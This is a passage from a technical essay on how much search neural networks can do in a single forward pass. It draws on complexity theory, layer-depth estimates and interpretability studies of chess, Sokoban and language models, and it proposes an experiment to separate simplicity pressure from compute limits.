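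Pachocki publicly confirmed only that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", in a statement quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* The statement does not mention loops or give a number of layers. Raschka, writing shortly after Astra's release, thought the model highly likely to use some form of looping but stressed that there was no official confirmation. A standard transformer with up to twice as many layers as GPT-4 would fit Pachocki's statement as well as a looped one would.

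Kahn cites studies in which looped transformers matched standard ones with 50–90% less computing power. The comparisons at equal training computation found no savings that large, and each additional pass through a set of layers takes as much computation as the first. If Astra uses loops, they probably save parameters more than computation.

The limit on depth matters more for search than the choice of architecture. If Astra is at most twice as deep as GPT-4, looping lets it perform few more dependent steps than an ordinary model of that depth could. Looping could still let the network reuse one step's weights several times, which would shorten the description of a short search. Astra has three or four loops by the essay's guess, but OpenAI has not published a number. With four loops, the search in the worked example would take 8 million bits instead of 32 million, but only if all 32 steps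 fit within the available depth.

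## How much search fits in one forward pass

A search whose steps depend on one another needs a network deep enough to run them in order. A language model does a lot of computation in one forward pass, but most of it runs in parallel. How much search fits in a pass therefore depends on how much of the search can run in parallel.

### Wide but shallow

A transformer represents each token of its input as a long list of numbers, called a vector. In each layer, an attention step adds information from other tokens' vectors to each vector, and a feed-forward step then transforms each vector separately. A layer processes all the tokens at once, but it needs the previous layer's output, and within one pass no information moves from a later layer back to an earlier one. Google's Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, uses 1,152 numbers per token and accepts up to 32,768 tokens. With an input of that length, each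 layer updates about 38 million numbers in parallel, but the pass makes only 26 such updates in sequence.

This shape makes training fast, because the hardware can process every token of a text at once, but also limits what the network can compute. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proves that transformers can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, provided the precision of their numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. A problem is in TC⁰ if circuits of a fixed depth can solve it for inputs of any length, using a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of that length. The limit comes from parallelism itself, so any architecture that trains efficiently at very large scale would probably have a similar one.

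### Planning when outcomes are uncertain

A Markov decision process is a standard model of planning under uncertainty. In each state, the planner picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state with known probabilities. If $V_{t+1}(s')$ is the best expected total reward from state $s'$ onwards, then the best total one step earlier is

$$V_t(s) = \max_a \Big[ r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{t+1}(s') \Big]$$

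where $r$ is the reward and $p$ the probability of each next state. Working backwards from the last step in this way compares every action in every state, so it is search in the narrow sense. It doesn't take much computation. With 100 states, 10 actions and 64 steps, it needs about 6.4 million multiply-adds. But it takes 64 rounds, and each has to wait for the one before.

Planning probably can't be done in far fewer rounds. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) proved that planning in Markov decision processes is P-complete. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NC is the class that many processors working together can solve in a number of rounds that grows only like a power of the logarithm of the problem's size. Because planning is P-complete, if it were in NC, every problem in P would be too, and complexity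 theorists widely conjecture that this is not the case. Brown-Cohen and colleagues infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning within a single forward pass.

The difficulty comes from uncertain outcomes. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that planning is very fast in parallel when every action has a certain outcome. A planner can join single steps into the best two-step routes between every pair of states, join those into the best four-step routes, and reach 64 steps after six rounds. When outcomes are uncertain, the planner cannot choose which state the first half of a plan will end in. It can only choose among probability distributions over states, and there are far too many of those to tabulate.

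Storing the answers in advance doesn't always help either. If the planner can observe only part of the state, there is probably no efficient procedure for following an optimal policy, even after unlimited precomputation. Training is a form of precomputation, so on the hardest problems of this kind, a network can only approximate an optimal policy, whether it searches or uses heuristics.

These results are asymptotic, so they describe how the required depth grows with problem size but don't establish whether a 26-layer network can plan ten steps ahead among a hundred states. They also concern exact solutions to the worst cases, while a network usually needs only a good plan for a typical case.

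A transformer may be able to solve a problem at practical sizes even if no fixed depth is enough for every size. Under standard conjectures, transformers of fixed depth also cannot solve graph connectivity, the problem of whether a path links two vertices. But Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that depth only has to grow with the logarithm of the graph's size. By their count, 32 layers are enough for any graph with up to 128 vertices, and each doubling takes two more layers, so 80 layers are enough for 2.1 billion vertices. Logarithmic depth would not be enough for planning under uncertainty, which is P-complete, unless NC and P were the same, because a network whose depth grows this slowly is still highly parallel.

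### Searching by doubling

Trained networks can learn the kind of parallel search that works for certain outcomes. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) gave small transformers the edges of a directed graph without cycles, a start and a goal. The network had to output the next vertex on a path from the start to the goal. They measured difficulty by lookahead, roughly how many steps ahead one must search to tell the right branch from the wrong ones.

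In ordinary random graphs, the lookahead is usually only one or two steps, and a network trained on such graphs did badly on longer searches. So the researchers designed a balanced set of graphs, in which all lookaheads were equally common and shortcuts did not work. A six-layer network trained on 883 million examples from a balanced set, with up to 41 vertices per graph, solved new problems of every type almost perfectly. Another network, trained only on lookaheads of up to 12, also handled lookaheads of 13 and 14, but not longer ones.

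To find out how the trained networks did this, Saparov and colleagues altered attention weights one at a time, marked those that affected the answer and traced the information each one carried. They repeated this for 2,000 inputs and found the same algorithm, which they call path merging, in almost all of them. They did not find it in an untrained network.

In path merging, the vector for each vertex stores a set of vertices that it can reach. Each layer extends this set by adding the set stored for one of its farthest vertices. If vertex 1 can reach vertex 3, and vertex 3 can reach vertex 5, the network adds vertex 5 to the set for vertex 1. When both sets extend eight steps, the merged set extends sixteen, so six layers of merging can cover 64 steps, starting from single edges. Exploring one step per layer would take 64 layers. The trained networks often merged smaller sets than they could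 have, probably because they had more layers than their training problems required.

This is search in the narrow sense, because the network represents several possible next steps and checks which one leads to the goal. The search is also wasteful, because it works out what every vertex can reach, including vertices irrelevant to the question.

A recent proof gives a similar rate of growth. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, studied transformers that write out a depth-first search one vertex at a time, and asked how far such a network can look ahead before each move. They proved that $k$ layers, for any $k$ of at least three, are enough to look ahead

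$$1 + 2^{k-3}$$

steps, so nine layers can look 65 steps ahead. This shows that suitable weights exist. They also proved that training can find suitable weights, but only for a two-layer network that does the basic depth-first search, and only with carefully chosen training data.

### What training finds

Doubling makes deep search possible in a shallow network, but gradient descent often fails to find the doubling method. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks on graphs of increasing size, with 14 random starts for each size. As the graphs grew, the share of networks that learned the task fell almost to zero. They then fixed the graphs at 31 vertices and varied the network size. Larger networks reached an intermediate plateau sooner but needed at least as much training to get past it. Too little depth cannot explain this, since a path through 31 vertices has at most 30 steps,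 and five doublings cover 32.

In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) found a case in which training selects a heuristic even though the network could run the algorithm. They proved that a simplified transformer with $L$ layers can determine connectivity if the shortest path between any two connected vertices has at most $3^L$ steps. Each vertex keeps a set of vertices it is known to connect to, and in each layer it can attend to any vertex whose set overlaps its own and copy that vertex's set. If both sets extend $r$ steps, the other vertex can be $2r$ steps away and its set extends $r$ steps further, so the reach triples to $3r$.

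Two layers should therefore handle paths of up to nine steps. Ye and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on random graphs with 20 vertices, and the networks were almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind. But the networks got almost no graphs entirely right when tested on pairs of separate ten-vertex chains, where no path has more than nine steps. They had learned to guess that two vertices are connected if both have many edges.

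Ye and colleagues analyzed training to explain why. Some of the random graphs contained paths too long for the network. On those graphs the algorithm misses real connections, while the rule about edges often gets them right, so gradient descent strengthens the rule. When the researchers left those graphs out, both the simplified and the standard transformers learned the algorithm.

This supports and extends Vendrov's argument that scarce computation favours heuristics. Problems too deep for the network to search made it rely on a heuristic even on problems it could have searched. Connectivity also has a short, exact algorithm, which the compression argument would seem to favour. But the algorithm did not fit all the training data within two layers, and the heuristic could make up for some of its errors.

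Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, measured how many dependent steps networks can learn to chain when they get feedback only on the final answer. They used star graphs, which have a central vertex and several branches of equal length. The network had to name the first vertex on the branch that ends at a given target. Each network trained on branches of only one length, so it could not master short problems first.

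An eight-layer transformer trained from scratch learned to solve problems with three steps but not four, and adding layers or attention heads did not help. The pretrained models GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five steps after fine-tuning. GPT-5.4 reached seven with its written reasoning switched off. Xu and colleagues gave it worked examples in the prompt because OpenAI doesn't let outside developers fine-tune it. These figures are generous because they count any performance clearly above chance. Larger models improved much more at handling many branches than at handling long ones.

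The limit seems to come mainly from what training discovers. Eight layers could in principle cover hundreds of steps if each layer doubled the number of steps covered. Models trained on five-step problems could solve some problems with up to eight steps, even though models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing. A network gets no useful signal from a long problem until it has learned nearly the whole procedure, which is the reachability problem that Hubinger and colleagues raised. Saparov and colleagues avoid this problem by using balanced graphs, which mix short searches with long ones. Ordinary text also contains problems of many depths, so language models may learn longer chains in other domains than they do on star graphs.

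Star graphs are a better test of serial depth than of search. The small transformer's attention patterns suggest that it usually started at the target and followed the branch back to the centre. Each vertex on a branch has only one vertex before it, so this procedure never has to compare alternatives. A network that can manage only five or seven of these steps would probably do no better at a search that also had to choose between branches at every step.

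### What a wide search uses up

Path merging works on graphs because many paths share the same vertices. A graph of 41 vertices can contain billions of paths, but the network only needs to record which vertices can reach which others, and there are just 1,681 pairs. The prompt also lists every vertex, whereas in most planning problems the planner has to generate the states itself, and their number grows with every step.

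A chess position has about 30 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead, counting both players' moves, leads to $30^4$ = 810,000 final positions. Finding the best of 30 options takes five rounds of pairwise comparisons, so the comparisons for all four moves take about 20 rounds in sequence. Judging all 810,000 positions at once is a bigger obstacle for the network than this serial depth. The table divides the 5 billion multiply-adds in Vendrov's example among the final positions.

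| Moves ahead | Final positions | Multiply-adds per position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 167 million |
| 2 | 900 | 5.6 million |
| 3 | 27,000 | 185,000 |
| 4 | 810,000 | 6,200 |
| 5 | 24.3 million | 206 |

The chess network of Ruoss and colleagues has 270 million parameters, so it uses at least roughly 270 million multiply-adds to judge one move. The compute budget allows about 18 such judgements, fewer than searching one move ahead requires. Memory is also a constraint, since storing a yes-or-no verdict for each of the 810,000 positions would fill the 100 kilobytes that Vendrov allows for intermediate results. Large current models have much bigger budgets, but each further move of lookahead multiplies the computation by 30.

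Chess engines avoid most of this work by pruning. Once an engine finds a strong reply to a move, it can often drop that move without examining the other replies. In the best case, a four-move search evaluates only 1,799 positions instead of 810,000. But pruning relies on earlier results, so it adds steps that must run in sequence, and a single forward pass has room for few of them. The pass could evaluate every position at once to reduce the number of sequential steps, or prune to reduce total computation, but it is hard to do both.

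A network could still search a few promising moves if good heuristics proposed them. With three candidates at each turn, four moves lead to only 81 final positions, which leaves about 62 million multiply-adds for each. Vendrov and Shah considered this hybrid of heuristics and a small search plausible.

### How deep current models are

The depth bounds that Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated for Gemma 3 look large beside these numbers, but they count individual arithmetic operations.

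| Model | Layers | Upper bound on depth | Depth per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 173 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 183 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 182 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 188 |

The counting method is the one that gave 9 for the toy network with two hidden layers. A sum over the 1,152 numbers in a vector takes 11 rounds of adding in pairs. One layer contains many such sums, along with multiplications and adjustments of scale. In Gemma 3 1B, 22 of the layers look back over at most 512 tokens, and each adds 169 to the depth. The other four look back over the whole input, and each adds 181 at full length. The remaining 48 come from reading the input and producing the output:

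$$22 \times 169 + 4 \times 181 + 48 = 4{,}490$$

A search step such as merging two sets would use most or all of a layer, so the number of layers is a better guide than the number of parameters to how many search steps a model could run in sequence. The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times as many layers.

These are upper bounds, and they depend on what counts as one operation. Sheffield and colleagues count any function of two 32-bit values as one operation, which lets them pack numbers together and combine successive steps. Their bound for Gemma 3 1B is 1,954, less than half the earlier figure for the same model.

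Among models with public weights, they find that depth grows roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters active for each token, so a model with twice the depth has about sixteen times as many active parameters. If training computation keeps growing fivefold a year and developers keep dividing it between parameters and data in the usual proportions, depth would grow about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years. No open-weight model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000 on their measure.

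Two recent models are deeper than their layer counts suggest, but extra depth is not always useful for search. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 61 layers, each with two normalisation procedures of about 100 steps, which together add 12,200 to its depth. Each procedure works on only 16 numbers and has no learned weights, so it could not plan anything, and Sheffield and colleagues treat the high figure as a flaw in their measure. Kimi-K3's extra depth comes from a form of attention that updates a running state from one token to the next. Sheffield and colleagues find this somewhat more concerning than DeepSeek-V4-Pro's extra depth, though less concerning than the same depth from stacked layers.

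Models don't seem to use all their layers equally. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) found that layers in the second half of Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and OLMo 2 models contributed much less than those in the first half, and that skipping them had a much smaller effect on later computation and on the output. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) estimated how many layers contribute meaningfully in Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The number rose with model size, but the share stayed about the same, and it was no higher in versions trained to write long chains of thought. Models may therefore use far fewer dependent steps than their depth allows.

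### Three minutes without written reasoning

Researchers can also estimate how much thinking fits in the network itself by testing what models can do without writing anything out first. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks in areas including mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and tool use. For each model, they fitted a curve relating its success rate to how long the questions take people. The model's time horizon is the human completion time at which its predicted success rate is 50%.

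GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every 373 days since 2019, though the 95% interval is wide, from 167 to 691 days. Ward and colleagues also measured each question's difficulty by the smallest number of reasoning tokens with which o3-mini, an older OpenAI model, solved it. GPT-5.5's horizon on that scale was about 1,500 tokens.

The figures are rough. For some benchmarks, the human times are Claude Opus 4.7's estimates. Some questions test recall, so a model can succeed if it has memorized the answer. Some also require long answers or several turns, which gives the model many forward passes even though it cannot reason in text before answering. On the other hand, reasoning models have little practice at answering immediately, and better prompting or training might bring out more ability. The tests also predate GPT-6 Astra.

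The horizon has grown much faster than depth. At the estimated rates, the horizon would grow about fifteenfold in four years, while depth would only double. If models searched by doubling, a little extra depth could greatly extend their reach, which might explain the difference. Better stored knowledge and heuristics could also explain it, and that fits better with the star graphs, where a huge increase in scale added only a few steps. The trend is therefore a poor guide to what extra layers alone would do. The models also differ in width, training data and training methods, and running the same layers twice may not have the same effect as adding new ones.

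Success without written reasoning also doesn't show that a model searched. The time horizon measures how long a task takes a person, and a network may use a different method. A person might spend three minutes comparing moves in a chess position, while a network trained on billions of Stockfish's estimates can recognise a good move without looking several moves ahead. Similarly, a network that immediately names the birthplace of a film's director needs enough depth to recall the director and then the birthplace, but it doesn't need to compare alternatives.

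## What trained networks have been found to do

Researchers have looked inside several game-playing networks to find out whether they choose moves by searching. A network that represents its own future moves is looking ahead, but it may be following a single line of play without comparing it with others. Even if it does compare lines, training may have selected that procedure because it has a short description, because it produces results that the training target rewards, or because the architecture makes it easy to learn.

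### Future moves inside a chess network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero without its tree search. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and its Lichess rating is above 2600. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so researchers can look for information about a move on the squares it involves.

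Look-ahead is most likely where simple rules fail, so Jenner and colleagues narrowed 900,000 chess puzzles to about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version of it did not. In one, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and a White rook moves to h4, giving checkmate. The rook's move is the third, counting each player's turn as one move.

Jenner and colleagues first used activation patching, which copies some of a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, from one run into another. They paired each puzzle with a slightly altered position, for example with one piece removed, chosen so that the change strongly affected Leela's answer but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then copied the activations for one square at one layer from the altered run into the original. If this makes the right move much less likely, that square held information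 the network needed. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

The second method, attention ablation, blocks information from moving between squares through Leela's 360 attention heads. One head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's. Setting that connection to zero lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, while cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect. Other heads move information between squares the way a particular piece moves, including 22 for knights, 27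 for bishops and 29 for rooks. In puzzles that continue beyond the third move, Jenner and colleagues blocked the information leaving that move's landing square through the heads for the piece in question. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases.

The third method, probing, trains a small model to read a fact from the activations. A probe on the activations after layer 12 identified the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights. A probe can find information that a network never uses, but the patching and ablation results show that Leela does use this information.

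This is strong evidence that the network looks ahead in difficult positions, but not that it searches in the narrow sense. Jenner and colleagues followed one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares that line with others.

The result bears on the unrolling objection that gradient descent is unlikely to build the same step in many places. Leela's network has no loops, yet training produced heads for each type of piece throughout its 15 layers. These heads probably have simpler uses too, so their number doesn't show how much of the network is devoted to look-ahead.

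### Longer lines and rival moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applied the same methods to longer puzzles. Patching the fifth move's landing square affected the first move in most types of five-move puzzle. Probes predicted the seventh move's square better than chance, but with low accuracy. The seventh move, the player's own fourth, seems to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

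The mechanism depends heavily on the type of position. The layer-12 head matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and the next move lands on a different square, especially if that next move gives checkmate. Longer lines without a checkmate rely more on another head in the same layer, and when the first three moves all land on different squares, no single head has a strong effect. This looks more like several specialised mechanisms than one general search routine. However, the layer-12 head seems to respond to the same pattern whether it occurs at moves one to three, three to five or five to seven, so the network has not learned a separate mechanism for each distance.

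To test whether Leela compares lines of play, Cruz selected 609 positions with two good moves, each of which Leela gave a probability of around a half. Patching the third-move square of one line often made the first move of the other line more likely, so the network's choice depended on where both moves would lead. Part of this effect is automatic, because the probabilities must add up to one and weakening one move strengthens the rest. But the network still has to follow both lines some way ahead for the patch to matter.

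This is modest evidence that Leela evaluates at least two candidates in some positions. Cruz concedes that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The result supports the commenter who told Vendrov that AlphaZero's policy network, which is closely similar to Leela's, does search, though searching two lines is very little search.

### Solutions that the network discards

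Even when the network's look-ahead finds the right move, the network may not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied the same 15-layer network's output stage to the activations after each layer to see which move it would play if it stopped there. Playing strength rises to only 1,117 Elo after twelve layers, then to 2,268 after all fifteen.

In many puzzles, a middle layer favored the right move but the final output did not. Using selection rules like those of Jenner and colleagues, Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. Look-ahead still operated in the forgotten puzzles. Patching the third move's landing square had an unusually large effect, and probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Cutting the single connection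 in the layer-12 head again made the right move much less likely in many puzzles.

The right line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and the network played a quiet move instead in 68.3%. Nearly half of these puzzles ended in checkmate. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the network still had the right answer after the last attention step, so the final feed-forward step must have replaced it.

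Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers had learned to favor safe play. They tested this by steering the network, adding a chosen direction to its activations. Adding a direction at layer 13 that reduced the weight on the opponent's threats recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 more but fail 129 it had previously solved.

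The steering result is good evidence that a preference for safety causes many of the errors. But with steering, the network also solved about a third of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before, so steering does more than recover answers that look-ahead had already found. It may also push the network towards sacrifices and checks, which are often correct in puzzles. Together, the experiments suggest that the network combines look-ahead with heuristics, and that the heuristics can outweigh look-ahead when they favour different moves. So finding look-ahead inside a network is not enough to predict what the network will do.

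Leela's training also makes it hard to say which pressure selected the look-ahead, because the policy network is trained to reproduce the results of a tree search. For each position, its target is the share of visits that the search gave to each move. When Sandmann and colleagues ran this search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the right move 93.1% of its visits on average. The training objective would therefore have favoured the right move if these positions had come up in training, so the network's errors come from how it generalizes.

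Training on a target like this strongly rewards a network for approximating search, whatever its simplicity bias. The network could do so with look-ahead, heuristics or both. Leela shows that look-ahead can be part of the best solution gradient descent finds within 15 layers, but not that training favored look-ahead because it has a short description.

### Plans on a Sokoban grid

Networks can learn to play Sokoban from reward alone, without examples of search to imitate. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

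Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, asked whether a general-purpose recurrent network could learn to plan without a built-in model of the game. Their design, DRC, is a stack of layers with memory, and the stack runs several times before each action. The main version has three layers and runs them three times, which gives nine layers of computation in sequence, and it carries its memory over to the next action. The table shows the percentage of new levels that this network and several alternatives solved.

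| Network | After 20 million training steps | After 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| DRC, three layers and three repeats | 80% | 99% |
| Large residual network without recurrence | 14% | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | 25% | 92% |
| I2A, which simulates possible futures | 21% | 84% |
| VIN, with a built-in planning procedure | 12% | 56% |

DRC outperformed two networks designed for planning. Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, such as whether the network generalized to new levels and benefited from extra time. But these tests can't rule out heuristics, and the non-recurrent network scored 96%, so good performance doesn't require recurrence.

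In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained small probes on the internal activations of a DRC network. For each square, the probes predicted the direction from which the player would next enter it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. These predictions, drawn as arrows on the grid, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

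Bush and colleagues found that these represented routes influence what the network does. They tested this by building levels with a short route and a long one, then changing the activations to represent the long one. Changes in the final layer made the player take the longer path in 98.8% of trials and push a box the longer way in 80.6%, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for random changes of similar size.

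The network builds plans forward from boxes and backward from targets, extending several routes at once. If two boxes have routes to the same target, it often redirects one of them. When researchers block a route with a wall, it finds another. It also connects boxes to targets in levels with no player, where no plan could be carried out. This suggests that the network uses a general procedure for finding routes instead of a store of familiar action sequences.

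### How the network picks a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced much of this procedure to the weights of a DRC network. The network's hidden state has 96 channels, each holding one number for every square of the grid. Most channels represent routes. For example, in a channel for moving boxes right, a high number on a square means a box there will go right.

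Small sets of weights extend a route by raising the numbers on neighbouring squares, some continuing in the same direction and others turning a corner. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which the same weights carry back along the route until it disappears, leaving room for an alternative. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the stored values from the 59 route channels, the solve rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels.

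The researchers also found a mechanism that selects between routes. In a level with two equally good ways to push a box to its target, the network at first represented both with similar strength. Each representation then suppressed the other through the connections between their channels, until only the slightly stronger one remained. When the researchers cut those connections, both routes stayed active. The same mechanism appeared in four other networks trained from different random starts.

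This is more direct evidence of comparison than the chess experiments provide, because the network represents at least two candidate routes and has an identifiable way of choosing between them. The search is small, though, and the criterion is crude, since the strength of a route does not fall with its length even though every extra step reduces the reward. The network still tends to choose shorter routes because they connect a box to a target sooner.

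An earlier paper, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), looked for a value attached to each complete plan and did not find one. It concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not generate and evaluate several plans before choosing. The 2025 paper instead treats the strengths of routes as a kind of learned value and calls the network a mesa-optimizer. The later evidence justifies calling the process search in the narrow sense. Whether the network is also a mesa-optimizer depends on whether these strengths count as an objective represented inside it, since part of the network's preference for short routes exists only in how fast the strengths grow.

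### Paying for time to think

Extra time to compute helps the network most on hard levels, as expected if it builds its plan step by step. In the 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues made the network wait a few steps at the start of each level while it continued to compute. This raised its success rate by 4.7%, and the gains were larger on levels with longer solutions. Waiting more than 16 steps slightly reduced performance.

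Bush and colleagues tested this with levels in which the obvious first push seals off a corridor containing another box. To solve at least half of the levels, the network needed no extra steps of computation when the corridor was 2 squares long, two when it was 10, and three when it was 14. This fits a plan that spreads back from the far end of the corridor. The result shows that the network computes something in sequence, but a chain of rules that never compares alternatives could produce the same pattern.

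The network also learned to take detours that give it more time to plan. It sometimes walks in a circle at the start of a level, and its plan changes 60% faster during these detours than at other times. When Taufeeque and colleagues reduced the penalty for standing still, the network replaced some of the walking with waiting but spent the same total number of steps on detours. The detours therefore seem to help by allowing extra computation.

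In this setup, computation reduces reward because each step subtracts 0.1 points. Finishing a level earns 10 points, so a four-step detour is worthwhile if it raises the chance of finishing by about four percentage points. The network learned to take such detours, so a penalty on computation doesn't always select against planning.

Planning appears fairly early in training. Bush and colleagues found that representations of future moves largely formed within the first 50 million steps of a 250-million-step run, around the time the network began to benefit from extra thinking steps. In the networks that Taufeeque and colleagues trained, this benefit emerged within 70 million steps, then kept growing on hard levels but shrank on medium ones. Further training may have stored more of the work for medium levels in the weights, a form of partial amortization. The network might also have learned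 to build the same plans faster.

### Planning without loops

The recurrent design might explain why these networks plan, since it lets them reuse the same weights at each step. Two versions of DRC trained by Bush and colleagues provide a partial test. Both use the same number of steps per action, but one repeats a single layer nine times and the other runs nine separate layers once each. After 100 million steps of training, the single-layer network solved 84.9% of new levels and the nine-layer network solved 94.2%. With extra thinking time, the single-layer network solved 0.8% more of the medium-difficulty levels and the nine-layer network solved 5.3% more. Using probes and interventions, the researchers found plans in both networks.

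Maximum weight sharing therefore did not produce the best planner. But the single-layer network had only about a ninth as many weights in its core, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of weight sharing from that of capacity. The nine-layer network could also reuse its weights from one action to the next. Guez and colleagues found that it learned more slowly than the three-by-three version but reached a similar final performance. This fits Hubinger and colleagues' expectation that recurrence makes search easier to reach, but it doesn't show that recurrence is necessary.

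A network with no recurrence is a better control. Bush and colleagues trained one with 24 blocks of layers and found preliminary evidence that it too builds plans in stages. The planned box movements became clearer until about the tenth block, and the player's movements until about the sixteenth. In two of four example levels, the network had a workable plan by the tenth block. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues also reported a representation of plans that has causal effects in a non-recurrent network.

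Gradient descent can thus learn a step-by-step planning procedure even when each step needs its own weights. This is easier in Sokoban than in many other tasks because convolutional layers apply the same weights at every square, so one small rule for extending a route works across the whole grid. Bush and colleagues note that this architecture is particularly well suited to grid puzzles. Their results were less clear in Mini PacMan, where ghosts chase the player. Using probes, they found little sign of a plan for the whole episode but could predict some movements over the next 16 steps.

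None of these comparisons isolates the effect of simplicity pressure. In the main DRC experiment, Bush and colleagues applied weight penalties to the output heads, so an explicit penalty on the recurrent core is unlikely to explain why it plans. The architecture could still supply a simplicity bias, and the 900,000 training levels made memorization a poor alternative. But shared heuristics might also have been inadequate for puzzles with irreversible moves. If so, both the compression argument and Vendrov's account allow for search.

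### Chess without search, arithmetic and rhymes

The strongest apparent counterexample to inner search is the grandmaster-level chess network that Ruoss and colleagues trained on Stockfish's estimates. But Jenner and colleagues suggest that it may, like Leela's policy network, have learned to look ahead internally, because the two networks are similar in architecture and strength. Its training targets also came from a search engine, so it doesn't separate the effect of simplicity from that of the training signal any better than Leela does.

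Arithmetic in language models is clearer evidence for heuristics. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues (2025) found that language models do arithmetic with many heuristics instead of one general algorithm. Individual units respond to simple patterns, such as a number falling within a certain range, and make the answers that fit the pattern more likely. Together, the units often single out the right answer. Sandmann and colleagues contrast these findings with their own.

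Addition doesn't require a search, so this result doesn't directly show whether networks compare candidates. It does count against a simple version of the compression argument, because training produced a collection of rules even though addition has a very short exact algorithm. The cause could be limited serial depth, since carrying digits takes several dependent steps, or it could be the way numbers appear in training text.

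Language models can also plan some of what they write. Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before writing the second line, the model represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings. It normally ended the line with "rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed its representation of that word, it wrote a line ending in "habit".

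The model had at least two candidates available, and the chosen one shaped the words leading up to it. This is good evidence of planning towards a future word but weaker evidence of search, because two associations with a rhyme could become active without the model evaluating the line each would produce. Taufeeque and colleagues note in the 2025 paper that explanations of this kind apply only to the prompt studied. The experiment also doesn't show what pressure led to the planning. Human verse contains planned rhymes, so representing the ending early would help a model predict it, whether or not doing so is simple.

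### An experiment that could separate the pressures

Researchers would need to change one pressure at a time and measure how much the resulting networks search to find out why training selects search. Sokoban is a good setting because researchers already know how one Sokoban network, with only 1.29 million parameters, represents and selects routes. They could count how many routes each network represents for a box at once, and measure how much its performance falls when they cut the connections through which rival routes suppress each other. They should compare networks with equal success rates, because otherwise a network might appear to search more only because it had learned more.

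Changing weight sharing alone is difficult. Nine separate layers have about nine times as many weights as one layer that repeats nine times. Tripling the number of channels in the repeated layer would roughly equalize the weights but multiply its computation by nine. A better method would keep nine separate layers and penalize differences between neighbouring ones,

$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \lambda \sum_{d=1}^{8} \lVert \theta_{d+1} - \theta_d \rVert^2$$

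where $\theta_d$ stands for the weights of layer $d$. When $\lambda$ is zero, the layers are free to differ. As it rises, they become more alike, so the network has a shorter description but performs exactly as much computation as before. The table shows what each account would predict for this and three other changes.

| What to vary | If simplicity pressure drives search | If limited computation holds search back |
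|---|---|---|
| Penalty on differences between layers | More search as the penalty rises | Little change |
| Ordinary weight decay on all layers | More search, if small weights favour short programs | Little change |
| Number of repeats, with the same weights | Little change once a useful search fits | More search as repeats increase |
| Diversity of levels | More search when shared rules stop working | More search only if there is enough depth for it |

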